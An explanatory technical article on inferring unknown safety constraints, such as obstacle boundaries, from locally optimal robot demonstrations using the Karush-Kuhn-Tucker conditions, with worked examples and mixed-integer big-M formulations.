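# Inferring constraints from the KKT conditions of locally optimal demonstrations

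## Locally optimal demonstrations and the KKT conditions

In constraint learning from demonstrations, a problem in robotics and control, a demonstrator safely performs a task a few times, and an algorithm called the learner infers from the recordings which limits the demonstrator was respecting. The demonstrator may be a person or an existing controller. Nobody has written the limits down, and the recordings contain no violations to learn from. The problem becomes tractable if we assume that the demonstrator also kept some cost low, such as the length of the path. When a stretch of motion has a higher cost than some alternative, that is evidence that a constraint ruled out the alternative. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities from optimization theory, put that evidence into a form that a computer can solve.

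*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives the typical example of a seven-jointed robot arm working as a bartender. The arm must not spill the drink, hit the furniture, or get too close to the customer, who may find large sweeping movements aggressive, especially from above. A programmer would struggle to quantify the last requirement, but a person can guide the arm through a few acceptable deliveries.

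### Why learn a constraint and not a cost

Most research on learning from demonstration recovers a cost function (or its negative, a reward). A learner could represent a forbidden region as a high-cost one, but the robot would then enter it whenever avoiding it cost more. Suppose the learned penalty for cutting through the customer's space is 10 units. The robot goes around if the detour costs 4, but cuts through in a new task where the detour costs 15. A hard constraint rules out the shortcut however much the detour costs. Chou and colleagues also point out that different tasks may need different cost functions while the safety constraints often stay the same, so a constraint learned once can be applied to tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

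A constraint can even carry over to a different robot. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a speed limit, which applies to every vehicle, and tests the idea in simulation. It takes constraints learned on a walking robot called the Ant and applies them to two others, a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. The new robots reach expert-level performance under these constraints, but not under those from the two baseline methods.

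Cost and constraint are hard to tell apart, because a detour looks the same in the recording whether the demonstrator disliked a region or was barred from it. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) resolves this ambiguity by attributing as much of the behaviour as possible to the task reward and treating the rest as the constraint. KKT-based methods usually start by assuming that the learner knows the cost, and relax that assumption later.

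Both of these works belong to inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the main alternative to the KKT approach. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) compares the two approaches. The reinforcement-learning methods can handle unknown dynamics and very flexible constraint shapes, but they usually explore by trial and error and may break the constraint while learning it. KKT-based methods need little data, all of it safe, but they typically require known, smooth dynamics and a known general form for the constraint.

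### The demonstrator's problem

Write ξ for a trajectory, meaning the states x₁, x₂, … that the system passes through together with the controls u₁, u₂, … that drive it. The demonstrator looks for a trajectory that solves

minimize c(ξ)

subject to

- hⱼ(ξ) = 0 for every j (known equalities)
- gᵢ(ξ) ≤ 0 for every i (known inequalities)
- g(pₜ, θ) ≤ 0 at every time t (the unknown constraint)

The function c is the cost. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses a common choice, the sum of squared steps, Σₜ ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖², which is lower for short, smooth paths. The known equalities fix the start and the goal and include the dynamics, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), which determine where each control takes the system. The known inequalities include limits such as the maximum motor effort.

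The unknown constraint applies to the constraint state pₜ, a quantity that the learner can compute from the state xₜ. For a robot arm, xₜ might hold seven joint angles and pₜ the position of the hand. In the basic version of the problem the learner knows the formula for g but not the numbers in it, which make up the constraint parameter θ. Take a box-shaped obstacle on a plane. Here θ lists the four edges, and one suitable formula is

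g(p, θ) = min(x − left, right − x, y − bottom, top − y), for p = (x, y),

which is positive exactly when p lies inside the box. If there are several unknown constraints, g can stand for the largest of their values, so that it turns positive as soon as the system violates any of them.

Each θ splits the constraint states into a safe set and an unsafe set:

S(θ) = {p : g(p, θ) ≤ 0} and A(θ) = {p : g(p, θ) > 0}.

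The boundary, where g = 0, counts as safe, so a trajectory may touch an obstacle, and the constraint is tight at the states where it does. The learner tries to recover S and A for the true value of θ from a few demonstrations. Each demonstration is a recorded trajectory that reaches its goal and obeys all the constraints.

A demonstrated trajectory ξ is globally optimal if no trajectory that obeys the constraints has a cost lower than c(ξ). It is locally optimal if this is true within some neighbourhood of ξ. Around obstacles, a locally optimal trajectory is often not globally optimal. If a robot can pass a building on the left or on the right, the shortest path on the longer side is still locally optimal, since no small adjustment shortens it. The textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization* gives an example of constraints creating local solutions. The function (x₂ + 100)² + 0.01x₁²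 has a single minimum, at (0, −100), but adding the constraint x₂ ≥ cos x₁ creates local solutions near every point (kπ, −1) with k odd.

Chou and colleagues require only that demonstrations be approximately locally optimal. They argue that people are not always experts at the task and cannot reasonably be expected to find the best route overall.

### The four conditions

A mechanical picture helps here. Imagine the states of a trajectory as beads on a table. Identical springs, which would shrink to nothing if released, join each bead to the next, and nails hold the first and last beads in place. The energy in the springs is then proportional to the sum of squared steps. If nothing interferes, the beads settle into a straight, evenly spaced line. The pull of the springs on bead t is proportional to

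2(xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ),

which is the negative gradient of the cost with respect to xₜ, and it vanishes only when the bead sits midway between its neighbours.

Now suppose a photograph shows the beads at rest in a bent line. The springs pull the bead at the bend towards the inside of the curve, but the bead doesn't move, so an invisible object must be touching it on that side and pushing back. From the photograph we can therefore infer one point on the object's boundary and the direction the boundary faces there, but not how far the object extends behind that point.

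Known limits can also affect a trajectory. If a car takes a wide curve because its steering angle is limited, the curve is not evidence of an obstacle. The learner has to account for all known limits before it attributes a bend to the unknown constraint.

The KKT conditions express this balance of forces for any smooth cost and constraints. Each constraint has a multiplier, a number that measures how hard it pushes. The multipliers are λᵢ for the known inequalities, μₜ for the unknown constraint at time t, and νⱼ for the equalities. A locally optimal trajectory ξ has multipliers that satisfy the following conditions, listed under their standard names.

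- Primal feasibility: hⱼ(ξ) = 0, gᵢ(ξ) ≤ 0 and g(pₜ, θ) ≤ 0. The trajectory obeys every constraint, including the unknown one.
- Nonnegative multipliers: λᵢ ≥ 0 and μₜ ≥ 0. An inequality acts like a wall, which can push the trajectory back but cannot pull on it. The νⱼ may have either sign, because an equality such as the dynamics holds the trajectory from both sides.
- Complementary slackness: λᵢ gᵢ(ξ) = 0 and μₜ g(pₜ, θ) = 0. At least one factor in each product is zero, so a constraint can push only where it is tight. It may also be tight without pushing, as when a path that would have been straight anyway grazes an obstacle.
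- Stationarity: ∇c(ξ) + Σᵢ λᵢ ∇gᵢ(ξ) + Σₜ μₜ ∇g(pₜ, θ) + Σⱼ νⱼ ∇hⱼ(ξ) = 0. The gradients are with respect to all states and controls at once. The pushes of the constraints exactly cancel the pull of the cost. For a recording that is not quite optimal the left-hand side differs from zero, and its value is the stationarity residual.

A two-variable problem from *Theory of Constrained Optimization* shows how the conditions work together. The goal is to minimize x₁ + x₂ over the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2, so the cost gradient is (1, 1) everywhere. At the centre of the disc the constraint is not tight, so its multiplier is zero and stationarity fails because nothing balances the cost gradient. At the solution, (−1, −1), the constraint gradient is (−2, −2), and a multiplier of ½ makes it cancel the cost gradient. At the opposite point, (1, 1), where the cost is highest, the gradients cancel only with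 a multiplier of −½, which the sign condition forbids.

Kuhn and Tucker published the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions in 1951, and it emerged only later that Karush had derived them in an unpublished 1939 master's thesis (Farina, 2025, *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*).

### Where the conditions fall short

A trajectory can satisfy the KKT conditions without being locally optimal, because the conditions use only first derivatives, which cannot distinguish a minimum from a maximum. Norwegian University of Science and Technology's *Solutions to exercise set 6* (2019) gives the example of minimizing −x² for x between −1 and 1. The point x = 0 satisfies every condition, since the gradient is zero and neither bound is active, but −x² is largest there. Similarly, a path such as a string stretched over the tip of an upright egg can be balanced and still get shorter as soon as it slips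 to one side.

If a problem is convex, meaning that its cost and inequality constraints are convex and its equality constraints are linear, any point that satisfies the KKT conditions is globally optimal. Obstacle avoidance problems are not convex, because a straight line between two safe points can pass through the obstacle.

Under some wrong values of θ, the demonstrations all satisfy the KKT conditions even though not all of them would have been optimal. The learner cannot reject these values, so they stay in the consistent set F, the set of all θ under which every demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions. This makes the learner less precise but not less safe, because F also contains the true θ.

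That last claim depends on a regularity condition called a constraint qualification. Without one, even a true optimum can violate the KKT conditions. For example, when minimizing x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only permitted point is x = 0, so it is the solution. Stationarity requires 1 + μ · 2x = 0, but the constraint's gradient, 2x, is zero at that point, so the left side equals 1 for every multiplier μ.

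Farina gives a more geometric case. A point moves as far right as it can between the floor y = 0 and the curve y = (1 − x)³, which meet in a sharp tip at (1, 0). At the tip, the gradients of both constraints are vertical while the gradient of the cost is horizontal, so again no combination of multipliers balances it. The same problem would arise for a robot at the end of a passage that narrows to such a tip.

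A common way to rule out these cases is to require that the gradients of all tight constraints be linearly independent, so that none is zero or a combination of the others. If every tight constraint is linear, as with the flat face of a box and a robot with linear dynamics, the KKT conditions hold at an optimum without any extra requirement. Whether they hold can also depend on the formula used for a constraint. *Theory of Constrained Optimization* describes the same circle by x₁² + x₂² − 2 = 0 and by the square of that expression, and the squared version has a zero gradient at every point of the circle. A learner that used such a formula for g could not explain any bend in a trajectory.

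A failure of regularity is worse for the learner than the KKT conditions not being sufficient for local optimality. Without regularity, a locally optimal demonstration could violate the conditions under the true θ, and the learner would then reject the true θ. Chou and colleagues call the conditions necessary for local optimality and leave the regularity condition implicit, although their safety guarantees depend on the true θ satisfying the KKT conditions. Regularity is a mild assumption for smooth constraints and ordinary trajectories.

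### From unknown costs to unknown constraints

Inferring constraints from the KKT conditions grew out of work that used them to infer unknown costs. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, took the constraints of a convex problem as known and searched for the objective that left the smallest KKT residuals on observed decisions. In one test they fitted a simulated consumer's preferences from 200 purchases of five products, with a relative error of 6% on new data. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, extended the approach to continuous-time control with known dynamics and endpoints but no limits on states or controls. Unlike the earlier methods they compared it with, their method did not have to solve the planning problem again for every candidate cost. Englert, Vien and Toussaint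 (2017), in *Inverse KKT*, applied the approach to robot manipulation and learned the cost weights for sliding a box, closing a drawer and opening a door, with the contact and collision constraints supplied as input. Chou and colleagues later assumed a known cost and searched for the constraint, which could be nonconvex. They considered the closest precursor to be a 2019 method by Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger that recovered cost and constraint together, but only for convex constraints and from a fixed list of candidates.

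The mathematics is harder when the constraint is unknown instead of the cost. When the constraints are known, the learner can check directly which of them are tight along a recording. If the cost is a weighted sum of known terms, the weights and the multipliers enter the stationarity condition linearly, so Englert and colleagues end up with a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. When the constraint is unknown, the learner cannot check where it is tight, and complementary slackness multiplies two unknowns, μₜ and g(pₜ, θ). For many constraint formulas, the gradient of g also depends on θ, so the stationarity condition contains products of unknowns too.

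## Stating the inverse problem and solving a small case by hand

The demonstrator knows the constraint and looks for a trajectory. The learner has the trajectories and looks for the constraint, so the knowns and unknowns in the KKT conditions change places. With D demonstrations, numbered ξ¹ to ξᴰ, the learner's problem is to

find θ, and multipliers λʲ, μʲ and νʲ for each j = 1, …, D,

such that each ξʲ satisfies the four KKT conditions with θ and its own multipliers.

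This is a feasibility problem, so there is nothing to minimize and any solution is acceptable. The learner computes the gradient of the cost and the values of the known constraints once from each demonstration, so they are constants in the problem. All demonstrations share one θ because they obeyed the same constraint, but each needs its own multipliers because the constraint is active at different points on each trajectory.

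Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, state what the learner must know beforehand. Their setting has several robots moving around one another, but the list is the same for one robot:

- the cost, which determines where the trajectory would go if nothing stopped it
- the known constraints, including the dynamics, which determine what else could have stopped it
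- the formula for g, which determines what numbers θ contains
- a range Θ of possible values for θ

The learner also needs complete recordings of states and controls. This is restrictive because robots usually act on partial and noisy measurements, as Chiu, Zhang and Chou (2025) point out in *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations*.

A solver that finds a solution returns one θ, but other values may fit the demonstrations equally well. In symbols, the consistent set is

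F = {θ in Θ : there are multipliers with which every demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions}.

*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes F as a projection. Each solution is a point whose coordinates are θ and all the multipliers, and projecting the solutions onto θ means dropping the multipliers. A θ is consistent if it appears in at least one solution, so the learner only needs to establish that suitable multipliers exist and can then discard them.

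### A constructed example

Here is a constructed case, small enough to solve by hand. A path runs from (0, 0) to (2, 0) through one free waypoint (x, y), and its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths:

c(x, y) = x² + y² + (2 − x)² + y².

The gradient is (4x − 4, 4y), so without an obstacle the best waypoint is (1, 0), halfway along the straight line. An obstacle fills the strip from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5 at every height below θ. The learner knows the sides of the strip but not its height, only that θ lies between 0 and 5. In the form used for boxes earlier,

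g(p, θ) = min(x − 0.5, 1.5 − x, θ − y).

The robot can move the waypoint freely, so the problem has no dynamics. The constraint applies only to the recorded states, so it doesn't rule out the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which would cut through a corner of an obstacle of height 1. A realistic recording has many closely spaced states, which keeps such errors small.

Suppose the demonstrator makes a detour through (1, 1). The cost gradient there is (0, 4), so the cost would fall if the waypoint moved down. If the top of the obstacle is what holds it up, then g = θ − y near the waypoint, and its gradient is (0, −1). Stationarity requires

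(0, 4) + μ(0, −1) = (0, 0),

which gives μ = 4. Complementary slackness then requires 4(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = 1. The multiplier is positive and the waypoint lies exactly on the boundary, so the other two conditions hold as well. There is one solution, (θ, μ) = (1, 4), and F contains the single value 1.

Doubling g everywhere would leave the obstacle unchanged but make μ equal to 2, so the size of the multiplier has no meaning of its own. The important result is that μ cannot be zero.

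A second path over the same strip runs straight from (0, 3) to (2, 3) through (1, 3). The waypoint minimizes the cost even without the obstacle, so the cost gradient there is zero. A multiplier of zero satisfies both stationarity and complementary slackness for any obstacle height θ. Only primal feasibility restricts θ. The waypoint must be safe, so θ ≤ 3, and F is the whole interval from 0 to 3.

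The obstacle might even reach up to exactly 3, with the path grazing its top. The learner could not detect this, because the demonstrator would have taken the same path if the obstacle were lower or absent.

A demonstration that presses on the constraint therefore fixes the boundary at the point of contact, while one that does not only rules out the obstacle along its path. More straight paths, at heights 2.5 and 2, would lower the upper limit on θ to 2. But no number of them would raise the lower limit above 0, so the learner could never conclude from them that the obstacle rises above the ground, as it can from a single detour.

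### Pressing in the wrong place

A demonstration can touch the constraint and still not help the learner if it touches only a part the learner already knows. Instead of detouring through (1, 1) at a cost of 4, a demonstrator could go from (0, 0) to (2, 0) through (0.5, 0), which just touches the left side of the strip and costs 2.5. At that waypoint the cost gradient is (−2, 0), and the left side balances it with a multiplier of 2. This balance holds for every positive θ, so the learner finds out nothing about the obstacle's height.

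The path through (0.5, 0) is globally optimal, while the detour is only locally optimal. In this case the better demonstrator is less informative. The example also shows why the learner should not assume a stronger form of optimality than the demonstration satisfies. No value of θ would make the detour globally optimal, so a learner that required global optimality would find no solution.

Known constraints can also weaken the evidence. Suppose a known rule required the waypoint to stay at y ≥ 1. The rule pushes in the same direction as the top of the obstacle, so stationarity at (1, 1) now requires only that λ + μ = 4. If μ is positive, θ is still 1. But the known rule alone can satisfy stationarity, with λ = 4 and μ = 0, and then θ could be anything from 0 to 1.

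*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) turns this reasoning into a test that does not depend on the formula for g. The test sets the multipliers of the unknown constraint to zero and checks whether the known constraints alone can balance the cost at a given time step. If they cannot, the unknown constraint must be tight there. The detour passes this test only when the rule is absent.

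### What each condition contributes

We can see what each KKT condition does by removing one condition at a time and solving again with the two paths from the constructed example.

| Condition removed | Detour through (1, 1) | Straight path through (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| none | θ = 1 | 0 ≤ θ ≤ 3 |
| primal feasibility | θ = 1 | 0 ≤ θ ≤ 5 |
| stationarity | 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ θ ≤ 3 |
| complementary slackness | 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ θ ≤ 3 |
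| nonnegative multipliers | θ = 1 | 0 ≤ θ ≤ 3 |

The learner needs only primal feasibility to infer what the straight path implies about θ. For the detour, it uses stationarity and complementary slackness together. Stationarity forces the multiplier μ to be positive, and complementary slackness then requires the constraint to be active, which gives an equation for θ. Without stationarity, the learner could set μ to zero and would not have to attribute the detour to the obstacle. Complementary slackness rules out a positive μ when the waypoint is not touching the obstacle. If that condition were dropped, any obstacle height up to 1 would explain the detour.

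The sign condition makes no difference in the table because the learner is already given that the obstacle lies below. Suppose the learner instead considered a ceiling, with everything above θ forbidden. Then g = y − θ, its gradient is (0, 1), and stationarity gives μ = −4. The sign condition requires μ ≥ 0, so no ceiling can explain the detour. Without that condition, the learner would accept a ceiling at height 1 as the explanation, even though moving the waypoint down would reduce the objective.

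In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same mechanism to learn constraints from real videos, including one of a person reorienting and inserting a hammer. One type of constraint requires the squared distance between a tracked point and the centre of an object to be at least ρ. The learner isn't given ρ or the pairs of points and objects that matter, so it includes many candidate pairs in the problem, and the multipliers indicate which constraints are active. It then removes candidates that are never active and those whose boundary could be loosened without making a difference.

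For an active pair, ρ equals the squared distance at the moment of contact, so the estimate is precise but measurement errors affect it directly. Suppose the measured distance is d and the errors in the two positions add up to at most r. Qiu and colleagues bound the error in ρ by 2dr + r², provided that the dynamics are exact and the same moment of contact still determines ρ. For a distance of 30 cm and an error of 1 cm, the bound is 61 cm², compared with a ρ of about 900 cm².

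### Why many values usually remain

The constructed example has one unknown number, which one point of contact is enough to determine, but most constraints have more unknowns. Suppose the learner doesn't know the left and right sides of the obstacle either, so that θ = (left, right, top). The detour through (1, 1) still shows that the top is at height 1. It also shows that the obstacle extends under the waypoint, since otherwise the waypoint would be lower. The start and goal are safe and lower than the top, so the obstacle cannot cover them. The left side can be anywhere from 0 up to 1, and the right side anywhere between 1 and 2. The obstacle could be a thin post or a block two units wide, and F contains infinitely many combinations.

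The start and goal provide evidence about obstacles only through primal feasibility. Equality constraints fix the demonstrator's position at both points, and their multipliers can balance any cost gradient there, so stationarity can hold whether or not an obstacle constraint is active.

In this version of the example, F is a flat box in the space of the three unknowns, because two of them range over intervals and the third has a single value. More generally, Chou, Ozay and Berenson prove that F is always a union of finitely many boxes when the unknowns are offsets, such as the sides of boxes, and each enters an inequality of its own. At each recorded state, complementary slackness either sets an unknown equal to a measured value or leaves it free, and primal feasibility either bounds it on one side or leaves it free.

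F may need several boxes because a state can be safe in more than one way. When all three numbers are unknown, the straight path through (1, 3) is consistent with any obstacle no taller than 3, and with a taller one that stands between x = 0 and x = 1 or between x = 1 and x = 2, where there are no recorded states. These possibilities form separate boxes of parameter values.

In one example, Chou and colleagues use a single demonstration that reveals the left, right and bottom sides of a box-shaped obstacle but not its top. They expect such gaps to be normal in practice. In a cluttered home, for instance, a robot arm would have to make each of many constraints active before the learner could be sure of them all. A solver that returns a single θ hides this uncertainty, so the later steps of the method use all of F to determine which states are safe under every value in it.

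### Combining demonstrations

Each demonstration has its own set of consistent values of θ, and F for the whole collection is the intersection of these sets. This is because each demonstration has its own multipliers, so once θ is fixed, the conditions for different demonstrations share no unknowns. Adding a demonstration therefore either shrinks F or leaves it unchanged.

In the example with three unknown sides, the detour through (1, 1) fixes the top. A path through (0.5, 0) presses against the left side and fixes it at 0.5. A path through (1.5, 0) does the same for the right side, and only one obstacle is consistent with all three paths. Three detours over the top would have left the left and right sides as uncertain as one detour does. Demonstrations determine more of the constraint when they press against more of its different parts, and which parts they press against depends on where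 they start and finish. Qiu and colleagues use this in their work on active learning to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration.

Intersections can also be empty. If the demonstrator repeats the detour and the recording shows the waypoint at (1, 1.05), the two recordings require heights of 1 and 1.05, and no θ satisfies both. The measurements may be slightly off, the demonstrator may be imprecise, or the assumed cost or formula may be wrong. We cannot tell which from the exact conditions, and practical methods relax these conditions to allow for small errors. A wrong cost can still leave some values of θ in F, so a nonempty F does not show that the cost is right.

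Adding demonstrations also makes the problem larger, but only linearly. For example, the state of a robot moving on a plane is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. A recording with 100 states and 99 controls then has 4 × 99 = 396 equality multipliers for the dynamics and 8 for the start and goal. If each of the two control inputs has an upper and a lower limit, those limits add another 396. The unknown constraint adds 100, one for each state, which brings the total to 900 unknown multipliers per demonstration. Ten demonstrations have 9,000, but the number of unknown sides of a box-shaped obstacle stays at four.

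For any fixed θ, the multipliers are easy to find, even when there are thousands of them. All gradients are known numbers, and complementary slackness sets some multipliers to zero, which leaves a linear program that standard software solves quickly. The problem is hard because we must search for θ at the same time. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) treats a case with linear constraints, and even there the problem is only biconvex, meaning it is convex in the constraint's coefficients for given multipliers, and in the multipliers for given coefficients, but not in both together.

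Testing values of θ one at a time would avoid the joint search, but a box with four unknown sides and 100 candidate positions for each has 100 million combinations, each with its own linear programs to solve. This method could also miss the answer, because a demonstration that presses on a side is consistent with only one position of that side, which may fall between two candidates.

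## Making the problem solvable for nonconvex constraints

A standard solver can't handle the inverse problem directly, for two reasons. First, the multipliers and functions of θ multiply each other in complementary slackness and often in stationarity. Second, a constraint may require only one of several inequalities to hold. A solver can take a list of inequalities that must all hold, as when a robot has to stay on the inner side of every wall of a room. But a robot that must stay outside a box only has to be beyond one of its faces, such as to the left of the left side or above the top. That face can differ from one recorded state to the next, and the learner doesn't know where the faces are.

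The "or" also makes the safe set nonconvex. If the safe set is convex, like the room, the learner only has to deal with the products, and there are fairly simple ways to do that.

### Picking constraints from a list

*Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2018) removes the products by fixing the possible constraints in advance. The method computes the convex hull of all recorded states and controls, which is the smallest convex set that contains them, and treats each flat face of the hull as a candidate constraint. The position of each candidate is then known, so only the multipliers and the cost weights, which the method also learns, remain unknown. The problem is convex as long as the cost is linear in its weights. The method sums each candidate's multipliers over time and keeps the candidate if the total exceeds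 a threshold.

They tried this on a simulated pendulum whose motor could apply at most 5 newton metres in either direction, using two-second stretches of motion. In stretches that began within the first 0.96 seconds, the motor reached its upper limit and the method identified that limit. In later stretches the largest recorded torque was below 5, so the list contained a false limit, but the method discarded it because its multipliers were zero. The motor never reached its lower limit, so there was no evidence of that limit.

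Menner and colleagues also recorded three people who each used one arm to reposition a jointed object 15 times after a robot had moved it. Most of the limits the method found were on the shoulder. Adding these limits to the model reduced the average error in predicting a movement from 0.96° to 0.78° for one person, 3.26° to 2.45° for another and 1.87° to 1.56° for the third. Nobody knows the true limits in this task, so better prediction is only indirect evidence that the method found them. The threshold is also a weakness, because the size of a multiplier depends on how the cost and the constraint are scaled. Menner and colleagues fix the scale of the cost and describe the threshold as specific to the problem.

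A list of this kind cannot contain an obstacle. In the constructed example, the convex hull of the detour is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Two of its sides, y ≤ x and y ≤ 2 − x, meet at the waypoint (1, 1). To balance the cost gradient of (0, 4), each would need a multiplier of −2, which the sign condition forbids. Any other convex set that contains all three points also fails, because it contains the points just below the waypoint and so cannot stop the waypoint from moving down.

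### Alternating between constraint and multipliers

*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, by Papadimitriou and Li, searches for the faces of the safe set, which is the region where cᵢ · x ≤ dᵢ for every face i. Both the direction cᵢ and the offset dᵢ are unknown. The dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. If we knew which states touched which face, we could find each face by solving a small system of linear equations, with little need for optimization, since two contact points determine a line, three determine a plane, and so on.

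Normally the learner doesn't know this, so the method looks for faces and multipliers that violate stationarity and complementary slackness as little as possible. Finding the multipliers is a least-squares problem when the faces are fixed, and so is finding the faces when the multipliers are fixed, so the algorithm alternates between the two. It adds one face at a time and stops when another barely improves the fit.

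Alternating leads to a stationary point, where neither step improves the result further, but this point may not be the best solution. For example, setting all coefficients and multipliers to zero gives a stationary point, because while one group is zero, changing the other does not affect the fit. This solution is equivalent to having no constraint and explains none of the bends. Papadimitriou and Li start from random coefficients and suggest running the method several times.

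Papadimitriou and Li compared their alternating method with that of Chou and colleagues in a two-dimensional task with two straight constraints and ten demonstrations. The alternating method recovered most of the safe region, while the method of Chou and colleagues, run with ten query points, found only rectangles around the demonstrated paths. Both wrongly marked about the same small share of the unsafe region as safe. However, Chou and colleagues aim to certify states that are safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations, while the alternating method returns one best guess and does not indicate how many other constraints would fit. Papadimitriou and Li leave unions of half-spaces, which obstacles would require, to future work.

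### Binary variables for obstacles

Chou and colleagues handle the "or" explicitly by writing the inverse problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here these variables are binary, so each is 0 or 1 and works like a switch.

MILP solvers can rule out many combinations of switches without trying each one. They first let the switches take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and then fix them one after another. If the program has no solution once a few switches are fixed, no setting of the others can help, so the solver discards every combination that includes those fixed values. A solver that finishes without finding a solution has therefore proved, up to rounding errors, that none exists. Chou and colleagues need such proofs to certify states, and the alternating method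 can't provide them.

The unsafe set in their formulation is a union of polytopes, which are convex shapes with flat faces. Consider a single polytope first. Each face n has a known direction aₙ and an unknown offset bₙ, which is one of the numbers in θ. The depth of a point p behind the face is

dₙ = bₙ − aₙ · p,

which is positive on the obstacle's side of the face and negative beyond it. The point is inside the obstacle if all its depths are positive. For a box on a plane, the depths are x − left, right − x, y − bottom and top − y, and the smallest of them is the function g from the basic setup. Changing θ shifts the faces but does not turn them, so the gradient of dₙ is always −aₙ, a known vector. This removes θ from the gradients in the stationarity condition.

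For primal feasibility, at least one depth must be zero or negative at each recorded state. Each face gets a switch zₙ, and the solver must satisfy

dₙ ≤ M(1 − zₙ) for every face n, and Σₙ zₙ ≥ 1.

M is a large constant, and this type of encoding is called a big-M constraint. If zₙ = 1, the inequality becomes dₙ ≤ 0, so the point must be on or beyond face n. If zₙ = 0, it becomes dₙ ≤ M, which always holds if M is large enough. The sum constraint ensures that the point is on or beyond at least one face, and therefore outside.

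Complementary slackness needs three more switches per face, here called qₙ, vₙ and wₙ. With μₙ as the multiplier of face n, the conditions are

μₙ ≤ M vₙ, −dₙ ≤ M wₙ, vₙ + wₙ ≤ 2 − qₙ, and Σₙ qₙ ≥ 1.

The switch qₙ selects the faces that can affect the trajectory. For a selected face, vₙ and wₙ cannot both be 1, so either vₙ = 0 and the multiplier is zero, or wₙ = 0 and the point is not beyond the face. This choice between two linear conditions replaces the product of two unknowns.

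Stationarity should include only the selected faces, so their multipliers appear there as qₙμₙ. This is again a product of unknowns, but one of them is binary and the other lies between 0 and M, and in this case linear inequalities can replace the product without any loss. The solver uses a new variable rₙ with

0 ≤ rₙ ≤ M qₙ and μₙ − M(1 − qₙ) ≤ rₙ ≤ μₙ.

If qₙ = 0, the first pair forces rₙ = 0, and if qₙ = 1, the second pair forces rₙ = μₙ, so rₙ = qₙμₙ in both cases.

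In the constructed example, the obstacle fills the strip from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5 up to an unknown height θ. The detour's waypoint (1, 1) is at a depth of 0.5 behind both the left and right sides, so neither side keeps it outside. The solver therefore has to set z = 1 for the top, which gives θ − 1 ≤ 0. Only the top's gradient, (0, −1), can balance the cost gradient (0, 4), so the solver also has to select the top and set its multiplier to 4. This requires v = 1 and hence w = 0, so the condition on the depth becomes 1 − θ ≤ 0. Together the two inequalities give θ = 1, matching the calculation by hand.

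Each recorded state must be outside every obstacle, so each obstacle needs its own switches at every state. A three-dimensional box has six faces with four switches each, so one box and a path of 20 states need 4 × 6 × 20 = 480 binary variables, which can be set in about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴ ways. Three boxes and five such paths need 7,200 binary variables. The number of variables grows in proportion to the data, but the solving time can grow much faster. Chou and colleagues note that enough polytopes can represent any shape, but that the method may be inefficient if it needs many of them.

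The MILP is practical for problems of moderate size. In the bartender task, Chou and colleagues used a version that tolerates small violations of the KKT conditions to recover 15 unknown numbers from five human demonstrations, which took 17.2 seconds on a laptop. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described big-M constraints with a general-purpose solver, such as the commercial program Gurobi, as a common choice for constraints of known form.

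### Choosing M

If M is too small, the inequalities still restrict the solution when their switches should have turned them off. For the detour in the example, stationarity requires μ = 4, but with M = 3 the inequality μ ≤ Mv allows at most 3. The solver therefore finds no obstacle height consistent with the demonstration, not even the true one.

A user will notice an empty result, but M also limits distances, and an error there can go unnoticed. Suppose M = 10, every multiplier is smaller than that, and a demonstration touches the left side of a box that is 12 units wide. At the point of contact, the switch for the right side is off and its inequality becomes right − x ≤ 10. The solver rejects the true box and accepts only boxes that end at most 10 units to the right of that point. None of these covers the last 2 units of the true box, so the learner would certify part of the obstacle as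 safe.

Setting M too large is less dangerous than setting it too small, but it still causes errors. Solvers treat a binary variable as 0 if it is close enough to 0. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and M = 10⁶, a switch that counts as off still allows a multiplier of up to 10. The detour's multiplier of 4 would then be allowed even if the obstacle did not touch the waypoint, so the learner would accept too many values of θ. A very large M also slows the solver down, because the linear programs with fractional switches then rule out very little.

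Chou and colleagues state only that M must be sufficiently large. A large enough value is easy to choose for distances, because the range Θ and the size of the workspace limit how far a recorded state can be from a face. Multipliers are harder to bound. If no other constraint acts on a waypoint, the multiplier can be computed from the cost gradient, as in the example. But when the dynamics and known limits also act on it, individual multipliers can be much larger than the gradient they balance.

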